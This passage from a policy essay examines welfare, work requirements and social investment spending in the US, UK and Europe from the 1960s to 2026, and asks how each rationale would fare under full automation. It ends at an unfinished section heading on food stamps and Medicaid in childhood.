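While Congress argued, the government was testing how families behaved when they received such payments. The first experiment began in New Jersey in 1968 and later took in families in Pennsylvania. Others followed in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. The Seattle and Denver experiment was the largest, with about 4,800 families. Researchers assigned poor families at random to a negative income tax or to a comparison group. They varied the guaranteed minimum income and the rate at which payments fell as a family's earnings rose, to see which mattered more.

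The payments reduced work, but not by enough to suggest that people would stop working altogether. The economist Philip Robins compared the results in 1985 and found that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, wives about three weeks less and young people about four. Wives worked fewer hours to begin with, so their reduction came to about a fifth of their hours, compared with roughly 5% for husbands. These estimates could be too high, because families had a reason to hide some of their earnings. They could also be too low for a permanent program, because most families knew that the money would stop after a few years, and people might work less if they could count on it for life.

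Under full automation it would not matter to anybody else if a family worked less, but the result for marriages is harder to dismiss. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that marriages in Seattle and Denver broke up more often when couples received the payments. This was awkward for supporters, since Nixon had promised that his plan would keep families together. In 1990 Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data and found no effect. They argued that the earlier work had included childless couples, whom a family programme would not cover, and families who had also received job counselling or training. Hannan and Tuma stood by their result, and the dispute was never settled.

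None of this can explain why the plan failed. Early figures from New Jersey, which officials released in February 1970, showed no fall in work, and the divorce findings came five years after the Senate had finished considering the bill.

### Why the plan failed

The sociologist Brian Steensland gives the best-known explanation in his book *The Failed Welfare Revolution*. Americans were used to distinguishing poor people who deserved help, above all those with jobs, from poor people who did not. Nixon's plan put a low-paid father and a jobless mother in the same programme and paid them on the same scale. Steensland argues that this threatened to extend the stigma of welfare to working families and offended people who thought the two groups should be treated differently.

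The fate of the plan's separate parts supports him. Congress ended up helping three groups in three different ways.

| Group | Nixon's proposal in 1969 | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Aged, blind and disabled people | National minimum of $65 a month | Passed a federal minimum income in 1972 |
| Low-paid working parents | Supplement to wages | Created a tax credit for workers in 1975 |
| Parents without work | $1,600 a year for a family of four | Kept AFDC and added work rules |

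Widerquist (2024), in *Review of The Failed Welfare Revolution*, makes a similar point about the tax credit, arguing that critics of the plan borrowed parts of it for their own policies in a form that strengthened the distinction between the deserving and the undeserving poor.

Cost is a weaker explanation. Conservatives objected that the plan would double the number of people on benefits to about 20 million, and $4 billion was a lot of money. But in 1972 Congress approved a more expensive 20% increase in Social Security pensions, whose recipients it thought had earned the money.

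Region and race are harder to separate from Steensland's account. In the lowest-paying state, the plan would have raised payments to a jobless family of four from $468 to $1,600 a year. Rieger reports that white Southern Democrats in the Senate resisted it because it required their states to give more welfare to African Americans and because they resented federal interference. The plan also threatened Southern employers who relied on cheap labour. A minimum income for old and disabled people posed little threat to employers, so the table fits this explanation too. The category of the undeserving poor was largely racial by then, since conservatives had made unmarried Black mothers its main symbol.

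The plan also lost support on the left. Many welfare-rights activists saw it as a cut for the neediest, and the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, called it "punitive, censorious, moralistic". This opposition mattered because the plan needed liberal votes to replace the conservative ones it had lost. The opposition does not fit Steensland's theory very well, because these critics wanted to abolish the distinction between deserving and undeserving people and thought Nixon was reinforcing it.

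Widerquist blames Nixon for the plan's failure, arguing that his speeches gave opponents their arguments and that he might have won in 1970 had he used more of his political influence. This is plausible, though it is hard to judge how close he came because the bill kept dying in committee. Nixon had told voters for months that welfare made people idle, and was then asking them to extend it to millions more. Michelmore cites a less charitable reading by the historian Bruce Schulman, in which the plan served Nixon well by dividing his opponents and defeating more generous proposals.

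*Beyond Deservingness* (2015), a study of how Congress talked about poverty between 1964 and 1996, argues more broadly that the categories of deserving and undeserving explain little about welfare policy. Its evidence includes the debate over the 1996 law that ended AFDC, in which Republicans described recipients as victims of an overly generous system and professed as much concern for the poor as Democrats did. But politicians can express sympathy for people and still treat them as a separate category, as Congress had done in 1971.

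A Canadian experiment in the 1970s comes closer to testing Steensland's idea. Under a scheme called Mincome, every resident of Dauphin, a small town in Manitoba, was eligible for a guaranteed income for three years. Calnitsky (2014), in *More Normal than Welfare*, read participants' own accounts and found no sign of social stigma. Even people with a low opinion of government aid felt able to take the money, and saw this as a practical matter rather than a moral one. This supports Steensland's view that stigma depends on how a programme sorts people, and that a programme open to everybody can avoid it. The experiment is less informative about voters, because Dauphin's residents received the money and did not have to agree to pay for it.

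## Work requirements in the United States from 1996 to 2026

AFDC continued for 24 years after Nixon's plan failed. Mothers on the programme had to register for work, but few found jobs that way, and by the 1980s both conservatives and liberals wanted to replace it. In 1996 Congress replaced AFDC with a law that limited how long a family could receive cash and set quotas for how many recipients had to work. The same law restricted food aid for adults without children. In 2025 Congress added a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

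### Obligation, wages and the supply of jobs

In *Beyond Entitlement* (1986), the political scientist Lawrence Mead argued that people on welfare should have to work, as other citizens did. He thought the government erred more by asking nothing of poor people than by spending too much on them. Mead believed that there were enough low-paid jobs and that many poor adults turned them down or soon quit. Because the jobs were so unattractive, he argued that the government would have to enforce work, and he compared this to drafting soldiers.

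David Ellwood, a Harvard economist, was more interested in what the jobs paid. In *Itasca Seminar*, a 1987 talk, he said that conservatives hated welfare because they thought it undermined work and family, and liberals hated it because it humiliated people and paid too little to live on. A full-time job at the minimum wage brought in about $7,500 a year, while the poverty line for a family of four was about $11,000, so a parent could work all year and stay poor. Poor families with a full-time worker qualified for so little help that Ellwood called them the poorest of the poor.

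Ellwood's remedy was to "make work pay". The earned income tax credit, a wage supplement Congress created in 1975, added 15 cents to each dollar that a low-paid parent earned. He suggested doubling it to 30 cents, which would raise earnings of $7,500 to $9,750. That was still below the poverty line, so he also wanted a higher minimum wage and medical coverage for working families. Unemployed parents would get cash and training for a year or two, then a last-resort job. Ellwood expected few people to need one. If many did, he said, that would be a sign that the economy was not producing enough jobs.

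He did not think that jobs alone would empty the welfare rolls. In Massachusetts, unemployment was down to 3% and poverty among two-parent families was 3–4%, against 12% nationally, but the number of welfare cases had fallen by only 10–15%.

Robert Solow, who had sat on the National Commission that dismissed the fear of automation in 1966, returned to the subject in March 1997, seven months after the new law. His *Welfare and Work* (Solow 1997) defended replacing benefits with wages on the grounds of self-reliance and altruism. He imagined a simple system that pays a fixed benefit to anyone without a job. Most people would rather earn money than be given it, so only those who could earn much less than the benefit would claim it. Everyone else would work, pay taxes and vote for the system, because they wouldn't want the poorest to live on such low wages.

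Self-reliance and generosity can both weaken. Claiming benefits becomes less shameful as more people do it, and voters become less generous when they see many people living without work or when benefits come close to low wages. Raising the benefit therefore adds to the rolls both by tempting people directly and by weakening the habit of self-reliance. Solow thought that asking recipients to work for the same income would repair both values, because recipients would gain self-respect and taxpayers would stop feeling exploited.

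Solow had some evidence about recipients from interviews that the research organisation MDRC conducted in 1986 with people in compulsory work schemes in seven states. About 70% were satisfied with having to work for their benefits, and more than 90% liked their jobs, most of which were janitorial or low-level office work. Fewer than a third thought they had learned anything, and three-quarters thought the employer was getting the better of the deal. Solow acknowledged that the sample was casual. It also included only people in the schemes, so it is weak evidence about those who had left or never joined.

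Solow was much less confident that recipients would find work. He read the research as showing that average wages had to fall by 2–3% to raise employment by 1%. Finding jobs for two-thirds of the adults on AFDC, around 1.75 million people, meant raising total employment by about 1.4%, which he estimated would require average wages to fall by 3–5%. Almost all of the cut would fall on unskilled workers, whose pay would drop much further. If a minimum wage prevented that, unemployment would rise instead, and Solow concluded that in either case "the working poor will pay".

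He concluded that the government would have to create jobs for former recipients and top up their wages for as long as they needed help. He considered this incompatible with time limits and doubted that the country would pay for it.

### What the 1996 law changed

Bill Clinton had promised in 1992 to "end welfare as we know it", and Ellwood joined his administration to help design the replacement. Their 1994 plan included subsidised jobs for people who reached a two-year limit. Republicans won control of Congress that autumn and wrote their own bill. Clinton vetoed two versions and signed the third in August 1996.

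The law replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). Under AFDC, any family that met the conditions had a right to benefits, and the federal government paid a share of whatever the states spent, so federal spending rose with need. TANF abolished that right and replaced the federal share with a fixed *block grant* to the states, totaling about $16.5 billion a year. Congress has never adjusted the grant for inflation, and by 2026 it had lost roughly half its value. A state that cuts its caseload keeps the money and can spend it on other things, such as childcare.

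Families could receive federally funded cash for up to five years in a lifetime, though states could exempt up to 20% of their cases. States also had to meet work quotas, which began at 25% of families in 1997 and reached 50% in 2002. A single parent generally counted towards the quota only by working or doing approved activities for 30 hours a week, or 20 with a child under six.

The quotas were weaker than they looked, because a state's quota fell by one percentage point for every 1% it had cut its caseload since 1995. The table shows the effect for a state that had 100,000 families on its rolls in 1995 and faced the 50% quota.

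| Families on the rolls now | Fall since 1995 | Quota after the credit | Families who must be working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 50% | 50,000 |
| 80,000 | 20% | 30% | 24,000 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

A state could thus meet a work requirement without getting anybody a job if enough families left the rolls for any reason other than tighter eligibility rules. This matters for the argument about automation because it would still be possible if no jobs were left.

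The law included time limits, as Ellwood had proposed, but no last-resort jobs for people who reached them. It also limited food stamps, later renamed the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Adults under 50 without children or disabilities could receive them for only three months in three years unless they worked or trained for 20 hours a week. The limit applied even if no employer had offered them work.

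### What the trials found

States had been experimenting with compulsory work programmes since the early 1980s, and MDRC evaluated many of them by randomly assigning recipients to the programme or to ordinary AFDC. Solow relied mainly on California's trial of Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a programme that began with basic education or supervised job search, followed by vocational training or unpaid work experience. The trial covered six counties, with 17,677 people in the programme group and 5,114 in the comparison group. Over three years, 56.7% of the programme group had a job at some point, compared with almost 51% of the comparison group. In the last three months, only 28.5% of the programme group had any work.

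Riverside County, where the staff were unusually energetic, did better than the other counties. Two-thirds of its participants found work at some point, although its comparison group did no better than the comparison groups in other counties. MDRC calculated that the government got back almost $3 in lower benefits and extra taxes for each extra dollar it spent in Riverside, so the county became a favourite example of welfare spending as an investment. But its advantage over the others shrank each year.

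Solow also described Michigan's decision in October 1991 to end a benefit of $160 a month for poor adults without children. Researchers interviewed 426 of the former recipients two years later. About 65% had worked at some time since the benefit ended, but in the month of the survey only 46% of those with a high-school education and 28% of the rest had jobs. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how many would have worked if the benefit had continued.

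The largest set of trials, the federal government's National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies, followed more than 40,000 people in 11 programmes for five years. Nearly all the programmes raised employment and earnings, and those that pushed people quickly into jobs did at least as well as those that began with education. But participants lost about as much in benefits as they gained in wages, so their incomes hardly changed. In most places the gains in employment and earnings had faded by the fifth year.

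Programmes that supplemented wages did more to raise incomes. In Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project, single parents who left welfare for full-time work received a supplement for up to three years. At the peak, about twice as many parents worked full time in the supplement group as in the comparison group, but the difference disappeared after the payments ended.

These results do not directly test the 1996 law, since the participants did not face a national five-year limit. The trials show that compulsion could move some people into jobs sooner, but they offer little support for the hope that a period of required work would make people self-supporting.

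### Who deserves credit for the 1990s

After the law passed, caseloads fell faster than almost anyone had expected. About 5.1 million families received AFDC at its peak in 1994, and about 2.1 million received TANF in 2001. The share of single mothers with jobs rose from 58% in 1993 to nearly 75% in 2000, and among those who had never married it rose from 44% to 66%. Poverty also fell. Supporters of the law see these years as proof that it worked, and the period is the best evidence that a benefit system can change how much people work.

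The effects of the 1996 welfare law are hard to isolate because Congress had greatly enlarged the earned income tax credit in 1993 and the economy boomed until unemployment reached 4% in 2000. Caseloads were already falling, and single mothers' employment was already rising, before 1996.

The economist Jeffrey Grogger attributed about a third of the rise in employment among single mothers between 1993 and 1999 to the Earned Income Tax Credit, about a fifth to lower unemployment and roughly an eighth to welfare reform. Bruce Meyer and Dan Rosenbaum also attributed most of the rise between 1984 and 1996 to tax changes. Henrik Kleven has since challenged this view. He examined every expansion of the credit since 1975 and found a clear rise in employment after only one, the expansion of 1993, which coincided with the economic boom and welfare reform. Single mothers whom the reform barely affected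 did not respond to the larger credit. If he is right, welfare reform and the economy explain much more of the rise than Grogger estimated.

The dispute is hard to settle because the causes probably reinforced each other. Time limits gave mothers a reason to look for work, the tax credit made low-paid jobs worth taking, and the boom made jobs available. Low wages rose in the late 1990s because demand for labour grew so quickly, although Solow had feared that former recipients would drive down the pay of other low-wage workers.

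Unemployment doubled to 10% in the two years after the recession began in December 2007. The number of people on food stamps rose by about 40%, but the number of families on TANF rose by little more than a tenth. TANF had replaced cash with work, so it had little to offer when jobs were scarce. Congress suspended the food-stamp limit in most of the country in 2009 and again during the pandemic in 2020.

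Solow's prediction about taxpayers did not come true either, at least in polls. Some Democrats had hoped that the public would become more willing to help the poor once recipients had to work. The political scientists Joe Soss and Sanford Schram compared opinion before and after the reform and found few changes. Spending did shift toward workers. The economist Robert Moffitt found that between 1983 and 2004 government aid to the poorest single-parent families fell by about a third, while aid to those with somewhat higher incomes, who usually had jobs, rose a great deal. A one-year exception came in 2021, when parents without earnings also received the full child tax credit.

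Moffitt's finding is good evidence that the expectation of future work helps keep welfare in place. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because Congress moved the money from people without jobs to people with jobs, and under full automation nobody would have a job.

### Food aid, Arkansas and Georgia

The effects of later work requirements are easier to isolate than those of the 1996 law, because the later requirements did not coincide with a large tax credit or an economic boom. Virginia restored the food-stamp limit in 2013 after suspending it during the recession. The economist Colin Gray and four co-authors compared recipients just under 50, who had to meet the requirement, with those just over 50, who did not but should otherwise have been nearly identical. Participation fell by 53% among people subject to the requirement, and homeless people were especially likely to drop out.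 They found no increase in employment.

In 2018, Arkansas became the first state to enforce a work requirement in Medicaid. The requirement covered adults aged 30 to 49, who had to report 80 hours a month of work or other activities. According to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*, more than 18,000 people, nearly one in four of those subject to the requirement, lost coverage in the nine months before a federal judge stopped it. Most of them had failed to submit paperwork correctly and on time.

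Benjamin Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, and his colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and in three states without a work requirement (Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas). They found that more than 95% of the people subject to Arkansas's requirement already met it or should have been exempt. "There was no significant change in employment," Sommers said in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Medicaid work requirements begin in Nebraska*. A defender could reasonably argue that people need longer than nine months to find jobs, but so few people were neither working nor exempt that the effect would be limited however long the requirement lasted.

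In 2023, Georgia began offering Medicaid to a new group of poor adults on condition that they worked or studied. State officials expected 25,000 people to join in the first year. According to KFF Health News, about 8,000 signed up in the first two years.

### The Medicaid requirement of 2025

The tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 made a work requirement compulsory for most states. The details are in CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid. From 1 January 2027, adults aged 19 to 64 in the part of Medicaid that states expanded to cover more low-income adults must do one of the following in a month:

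- work, volunteer or take part in a work programme for at least 80 hours, or combine these with study
- attend an educational course at least half-time
- earn $580, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25

Parents and carers of children under 14 or disabled people are exempt, as are pregnant women, people classed as medically frail, disabled veterans, people in addiction treatment and several other groups. States must check the records of applicants, and of existing members when they renew. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies, that person has 30 days to prove it.

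Supporters expect the Medicaid work requirement to lift people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). Most of the saving would come from covering fewer people. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 5.3 million more people will be uninsured by 2034. CMS expects 15% of enrollees to lose coverage, 9% because they do not meet the requirement and 6% because of paperwork, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

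Nebraska introduced its Medicaid work requirement early, applying it to new applicants in May 2026 and to existing members in July. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people lost coverage or were refused it. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% had not supplied the information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for reasons the state did not specify.

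The Georgetown centre, which opposes the requirement, attributes the losses to red tape. That is probably right for many of them, but no one can tell from a missing form whether the person had a job. The workhouse test of 1834 had the same weakness. Few people had trouble where Nebraska could check for itself. Of the 2,449 members who renewed because they were working or otherwise active, 97% qualified through their income, which a state can often find in its own records.

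In November 2026 CMS let states wait until July 2027 before cutting anyone off Medicaid under the new work requirement. Casolo (2026), in *19 states push for 6-month delay in Medicaid work requirement implementation*, counted 19 states and the District of Columbia in favour of a delay. According to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), about a dozen states had said publicly that they would use the extra time, while Iowa planned to start on 1 December as scheduled. States had until 11 December to decide. Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress, wanted to reverse the requirement.

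The 2025 law had already extended the work requirement for food aid (SNAP) to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. SNAP participation fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, a drop of 14%. It fell by about half in Arizona, where state officials blamed their own difficulties in applying the new rules.

### The conservative principle without jobs

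In *Universal Basic Income Harms Recipients and Increases Dependence on Government* (2018), Robert Rector and Mimi Teixeira of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, state the idea behind all these laws. They distinguish elderly and disabled people, who cannot support themselves by working, from able-bodied adults, who can and should. In their view, able-bodied adults may receive aid when they need it, but only if they work or prepare for work. They call this the core principle of the 1990s reform. They object to a basic income because it would entitle people who refuse to work to the same money as everyone else.

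The principle behind work requirements is to withhold aid from people who refuse to work, but under full automation there would be no jobs to refuse. A healthy 40-year-old would be in the position that Rector and Teixeira assign to a disabled person today, unable to earn a living through no fault of her own, so by their reasoning she would be entitled to help. Their objection to a basic income would also no longer apply, since no recipient would be choosing idleness over work. The end of work would therefore remove the main conservative reason for denying welfare, contrary to the argument that automation would remove the justification for providing it.

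This result depends on what counts as being able to work. In Restrepo's model, people can earn a wage above zero even when machines can do everything. If that wage were 50 cents an hour, a strict reader could say that anyone who turned it down was refusing to work. But Rector and Teixeira speak of adults who can "support themselves", which a person cannot do on 50 cents an hour.

The larger problem is that the laws do not follow the principle closely. Nixon's bill would have penalised people who turned down a suitable job. The Medicaid and food-aid requirements penalise people who do not complete enough hours, whether or not anyone has offered them work. Medicaid accepts volunteering, so Congress could keep the requirement indefinitely and make people without jobs do 80 hours of community service a month for their health insurance. Some of that service might be useful, but much of it could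 resemble the hole-digging that Senior and Chadwick recommended to parishes.

Lawmakers have usually relaxed work requirements when jobs were scarce, as they did for food aid in 2009 and 2020. The 2025 law instead abolished most of the waivers that states could get for areas with too few jobs. Nearly all states can now get them only for places with unemployment above 10%.

The Medicaid requirement has no exemption for people who lose their jobs to AI or other technology. The closest provision is a temporary exception that states may offer in counties where unemployment is at least 8%, or at least one and a half times the national average. At the November 2026 national rate of 4.0%, a county would qualify at 6%. If AI displaced a large part of the workforce, most counties might qualify at first. But the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it would fall as displaced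 workers gave up looking. If everyone without a job stopped looking, the rate would be zero and no county would qualify, however few people had jobs.

### What else defenders value in work

Supporters of work requirements want to exclude people who refuse to work, but they also believe that work is good for recipients. Solow thought that Americans draw much of their self-respect from earning a living, and the Canadian women whose interviews he quoted agreed. They said a job made them feel useful, gave them a reason to get up and earned them respect. One said of her low pay that "at least it's mine". Volunteering or caring for relatives could supply some of this, but money a person has earned would be hard to replace.

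Solow's model suggests that the loss of work would hurt less under full automation than it does now. He argued that a norm weakens as fewer people follow it, so if nobody earned a living, nobody would need to be ashamed of not doing so. The women he quoted disliked other people's contempt at least as much as their lack of a job. The model is much less helpful about who would pay, because it relies on a working majority that is generous towards a minority, and that majority would no longer exist. The money would have to come from the owners of machines, and Solow had no reason to consider how generous they would be.

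Mead's idea of equal obligation was that welfare recipients should do what other citizens did, so if other citizens did not work, recipients would not have to either. A government that still valued obligation could ask everyone, including the rich, for some kind of service, but it could not fairly ask only the people who needed its money.

Full automation would also remove the economic objection to paying people who do not work, which is that they will work less, but it would not remove the wish to save money. Taking Medicaid away from several million people cuts federal spending by the same amount whether they have turned down jobs or no jobs exist. A government that wanted the savings could keep the 80-hour requirement after the reason for it had gone, and Arkansas's experience suggests that many people would lose their insurance without having refused to do anything.

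## Spending on children and young people as investment

A 40-year-old on Medicaid can prove that she worked 80 hours last month, but a government that wants to justify spending on a six-year-old by work has to point to the job he will hold decades later. Since the 1990s this reasoning has developed into a policy doctrine called *social investment*, which holds that welfare states should spend on childcare, education and training to raise later employment. Spending on children is the clearest case of welfare justified as investment, and economists have measured some of its returns in detail.

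### How children became an investment

In 1994 a commission set up by the British Labour Party's leader, John Smith, called for an "Investors' Britain". It contrasted this with the programme of "Levellers", who wanted to redistribute income mainly through benefits. The sociologist Anthony Giddens took up the idea in *The Third Way* (1998), arguing that the state should invest in people's skills wherever possible instead of giving them direct financial support.

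Tony Blair's government, which took office in 1997, gave every four-year-old a free part-time nursery place and opened Sure Start centres for young families in poor areas. In 1999 Blair promised to end child poverty within a generation. His chancellor, Gordon Brown, often said that children were 20% of the population and 100% of the future.

The Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen and three colleagues set out the doctrine most carefully in *Why We Need a New Welfare State* (2002). They argued that Europe had few children and would soon have many pensioners, so it needed every child to grow up skilled. Gaps in ability open before school starts, which is a reason to spend early. Good nurseries would also help mothers, whose wages would lift families out of poverty, to take jobs. Esping-Andersen later calculated that Danish nurseries more than repaid their cost through the extra tax that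 mothers paid over their careers. Much of the return therefore did not depend on the children's future work.

In February 2013 the European Commission adopted the doctrine in its Social Investment Package, which urged governments to spend more on childcare, training and help with finding work. The package included a recommendation titled *Investing in Children*. Unemployment in the European Union was close to 11% and finance ministries were cutting budgets, so an economic argument for nurseries was timely. The Commission could steer some European funds towards these aims, but it could not make governments spend their own money on them.

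### What the new labels changed

Governments often began by moving a service to another ministry. Sweden transferred childcare from its social ministry to its education ministry in 1996 and gave preschools a national curriculum two years later. England made a similar transfer in 1998. Childcare that had existed to look after the children of working mothers became early education, which could also benefit children whose mothers were at home.

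Benefits for young adults changed in the same way. From 2004 England paid an Education Maintenance Allowance of up to £30 a week to teenagers from poorer families who stayed in school or college after 16. In 2014 Denmark replaced ordinary social assistance with "education help" for people under 30 who had no qualification. They had to prepare for a course, and most received only as much as a student grant, which was less than ordinary social assistance.

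Relabelling spending on children and young people as investment has a serious justification. National accounts treat a school building as investment and a teacher's salary as consumption, although the teacher probably does more for the pupils' later earnings. A minister who can persuade the finance ministry of this can argue for funding on the grounds that it raises future earnings, which the minister responsible for hospices cannot do.

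The investment argument has not protected budgets very well. After 2010 British governments cut spending on Sure Start by more than two-thirds and abolished the Education Maintenance Allowance in England. In 2025, after these cuts, the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, calculated that Sure Start had produced about £2 of benefits for every £1 spent.

### Critics and defenders

Ruth Lister, a British scholar of social policy, objected in 2003 that New Labour valued children as the "citizen-workers of the future". In her view, this approach gave little weight to a happy childhood unless it made children more productive as adults. She also worried about children who looked like a poor investment, such as disabled children and the children of asylum seekers. Full automation would strengthen her objection, because children whom the state valued only as future workers would lose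 their claim to support.

The Irish economist Brian Nolan doubted that anyone could separate investment from other social spending. Child benefit, for example, pays for today's dinner, but a well-fed child may also learn more. Unemployment benefit gives a skilled worker time to find a job that uses her skills. A government that counts nearly all social spending as investment cannot use the label to choose between programmes, and counting only some of it makes the rest start to look like waste. Nolan saw the political appeal of calling social spending investment, but feared that a purely economic case would push out other reasons for helping people.

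Bea Cantillon, a Belgian poverty researcher, pointed out that poverty among people of working age did not fall in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, even though employment rose in much of Europe. Many of the new jobs went to households that already had an earner, while benefits for households with no earner lagged behind wages. Better-off families also used the new services more. In most European countries, for example, toddlers from richer homes were more likely to attend a nursery.

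Defenders of the doctrine answered part of this criticism well. Anton Hemerijck, one of Esping-Andersen's co-authors, argued that a welfare state needs to build skills, help people move between jobs and family duties, and protect their incomes, and that each of these works badly without the others. Esping-Andersen had criticised Giddens for supposing that training could replace income support. Unequal access to nurseries is also a smaller problem in Denmark and Sweden, where most toddlers have a place. These replies hold for the doctrine as its best advocates understood it, but not for governments that paid for training by holding down benefits.

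Lister's criticism is harder to answer. The usual reply is that the two aims coincide, because a nursery that is good for a child at three also brings an economic return when she is thirty. That may be true today, but under full automation there would no longer be such a return.

### The Milburn review

The newest British example is the Department for Work and Pensions' *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026), a review of young people who are neither working nor studying. Alan Milburn, a health secretary under Blair, published it on 17 November 2026. Nearly a million people aged 16 to 24, or one in eight, were in this group, according to his interim report, the UK government's *Young people and work* (2026). Milburn asked whether the country would "invest before failure becomes entrenched", and proposed to guarantee every young person the chance to earn or learn.

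Milburn's interim report had already estimated that youth inactivity cost the economy up to £125 billion a year, according to City AM's *Milburn review*. NHS Employers' *Milburn report into young people and work* (2026) puts an individual's lost earnings at up to £300,000.

In *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review* (McFadden, 2026), the work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told Parliament that Britain spent £25 on the consequences of inactivity for every £1 it spent on opportunity. This ratio illustrates why Nolan distrusted the distinction, because the £25 presumably includes disability benefits, which help some young people to study and work. Almost two-thirds of those aged 16 to 24 who receive Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for the extra costs of disability, are in education or have a job, according to *Three figures we should all pay attention to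 in the Milburn Review* (Judge, 2026), written for the Resolution Foundation, a research institute that studies living standards.

Judge also sets out the sums behind the review's claim that its programme would pay for itself by 2036–37.

| Effect on the budget in 2036–37 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Extra spending on services for young people | −5.8 |
| More tax and fewer benefits, from 440,000 more young people in work | +2.4 |
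| Cuts to young people's health and disability benefits | +3.6 |
| **Balance** | **+0.2** |

The extra jobs pay back about 41p of each £1 invested. The other savings come from giving less money to young people with health problems, which the Treasury could do without investing anything.

Even a return of 41p in the pound looks optimistic. Judge calculates that spending £5.8 billion to put 440,000 more people into work comes to about £13,000 each, whereas past schemes spent around £30,000. At £30,000 each, the same money would put about 193,000 people into work. If each of them saved the state as much as Milburn assumes, the return would be about £1.1 billion, or 18p in the pound. Evans (2026), in *The Milburn Review reviewed*, calls the projected surplus "suspiciously precise" and regrets that the modelling behind it is unpublished.

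The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Benefit cuts for disabled young people risk Milburn's welcome ambition* welcomes the new services but opposes the cuts, which would roughly halve what young people are due to receive from the affected benefits. Most would get only a Youth Allowance of around £80 a week, or slightly more if they lived independently. The foundation, an anti-poverty charity, found that 49% of the under-25s on these benefits already went without basic items, compared with 25% of others their age. It expects the cuts to increase poverty and have little or no effect on employment, as similar cuts did in the past.

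McFadden accepted the guarantee and the proposal for local youth services. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026), a White Paper will follow in 2027, and young people will keep their current benefits while the government considers the report.

Full automation would remove the 440,000 jobs and the £2.4 billion. Milburn reserves a higher payment for a small minority with severe or profound disabilities, for whom work is not a realistic prospect. Under full automation, work would not be a realistic prospect for a healthy 20-year-old either, but she would receive only the Youth Allowance and have to keep taking part in courses.

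Some critics see an early form of this problem. Evans doubts that the proposed hiring grants fully address the risk that AI will eliminate entry-level jobs. In *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, Lee (2026) argues that if those jobs disappear, young people's survival should not depend on government-approved activities. Lee, who is on the executive committee of the Basic Income Earth Network, would give them an unconditional income, but he too calls this "investing directly" in young people, and a "springboard".

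In the Department for Education's *Government fires starting gun on new settlement for young people* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called youth inactivity "an economic catastrophe and a moral failure". The moral reason for acting does not depend on wages, and it is unclear how much the economic reason has influenced spending. Judge notes that the gap between public spending on pensioners and on the young has widened over the past two decades. The young have the best investment case, yet they lost ground to people whose working lives were over, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the promise of future work sustains welfare spending.

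### The marginal value of public funds

Judge thinks it is arguably the wrong test to ask whether the programme pays for itself, and economists have a better one. In 2020 Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies by their *marginal value of public funds*, which is the benefit to recipients divided by the net cost to government:

value = what recipients would pay for the programme ÷ (initial cost − later taxes and savings)

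A value of 1 means recipients gain a dollar for each dollar of net cost to the government. If later taxes cover the whole cost, the value is infinite.

Direct spending on the health and education of low-income children had an average value of more than 5, and many of these programmes paid for themselves. Most programmes for adults had values between 0.5 and 2. Several job-training schemes were below 1, although governments had defended them as investment too.

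An example shows why the values are high. Suppose a programme costs $10,000 per child. The family gets an immediate benefit that it values at $4,000, and the programme raises the child's lifetime earnings by $15,000 in today's money. At a tax rate of 30%, the child keeps $10,500 of those earnings and the government collects $4,500. Recipients gain $14,500 in total, the government's net cost is $5,500, and the value is 14,500 ÷ 5,500, or about 2.6.

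| | Gain to family and child | Net cost to government | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme, with later earnings | $14,500 | $5,500 | 2.6 |
| Programme, without later earnings | $4,000 | $10,000 | 0.4 |
| $10,000 in cash | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.0 |

Without wages, the family would be better off with the cash. To match the cash, the programme needs to add at least $6,000 to lifetime earnings, which is the gap between its cost and what the family thinks it is worth today. Full automation would therefore reverse the ranking of the programme and cash, though a dollar would still buy a poor family a dollar's worth of food. Cash would do slightly better than it does now, because some recipients today work less and pay less tax, and that added cost would disappear.

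The programme could also bring gains unrelated to wages. If it made the child healthier, and she valued that at $8,000, the programme's value would be 12,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1.2, even if she never earned anything.

Later research has raised some of the original estimates for adults' programmes. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimated that the introduction of food stamps had a marginal value of public funds of about 1, counting only its effects on adults. Studies of the children have since produced a far higher figure. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's estimate for the 1993 expansion of the earned income tax credit was a little above 1. Jacob Bastian and Maggie Jones calculated in 2021 that the government recovered most of the credit's cost because more mothers worked, but Kleven disputes that the credit raised employment.

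Estimates for children also depend on a forecast, because researchers usually observe people's earnings in early adulthood and project them over the rest of a career. A child who starts nursery in 2026 will turn thirty in the 2050s, so valuing her nursery place by her future wages requires an assumption about what machines will be able to do by then.

### Food stamps and Medicaid in childhood

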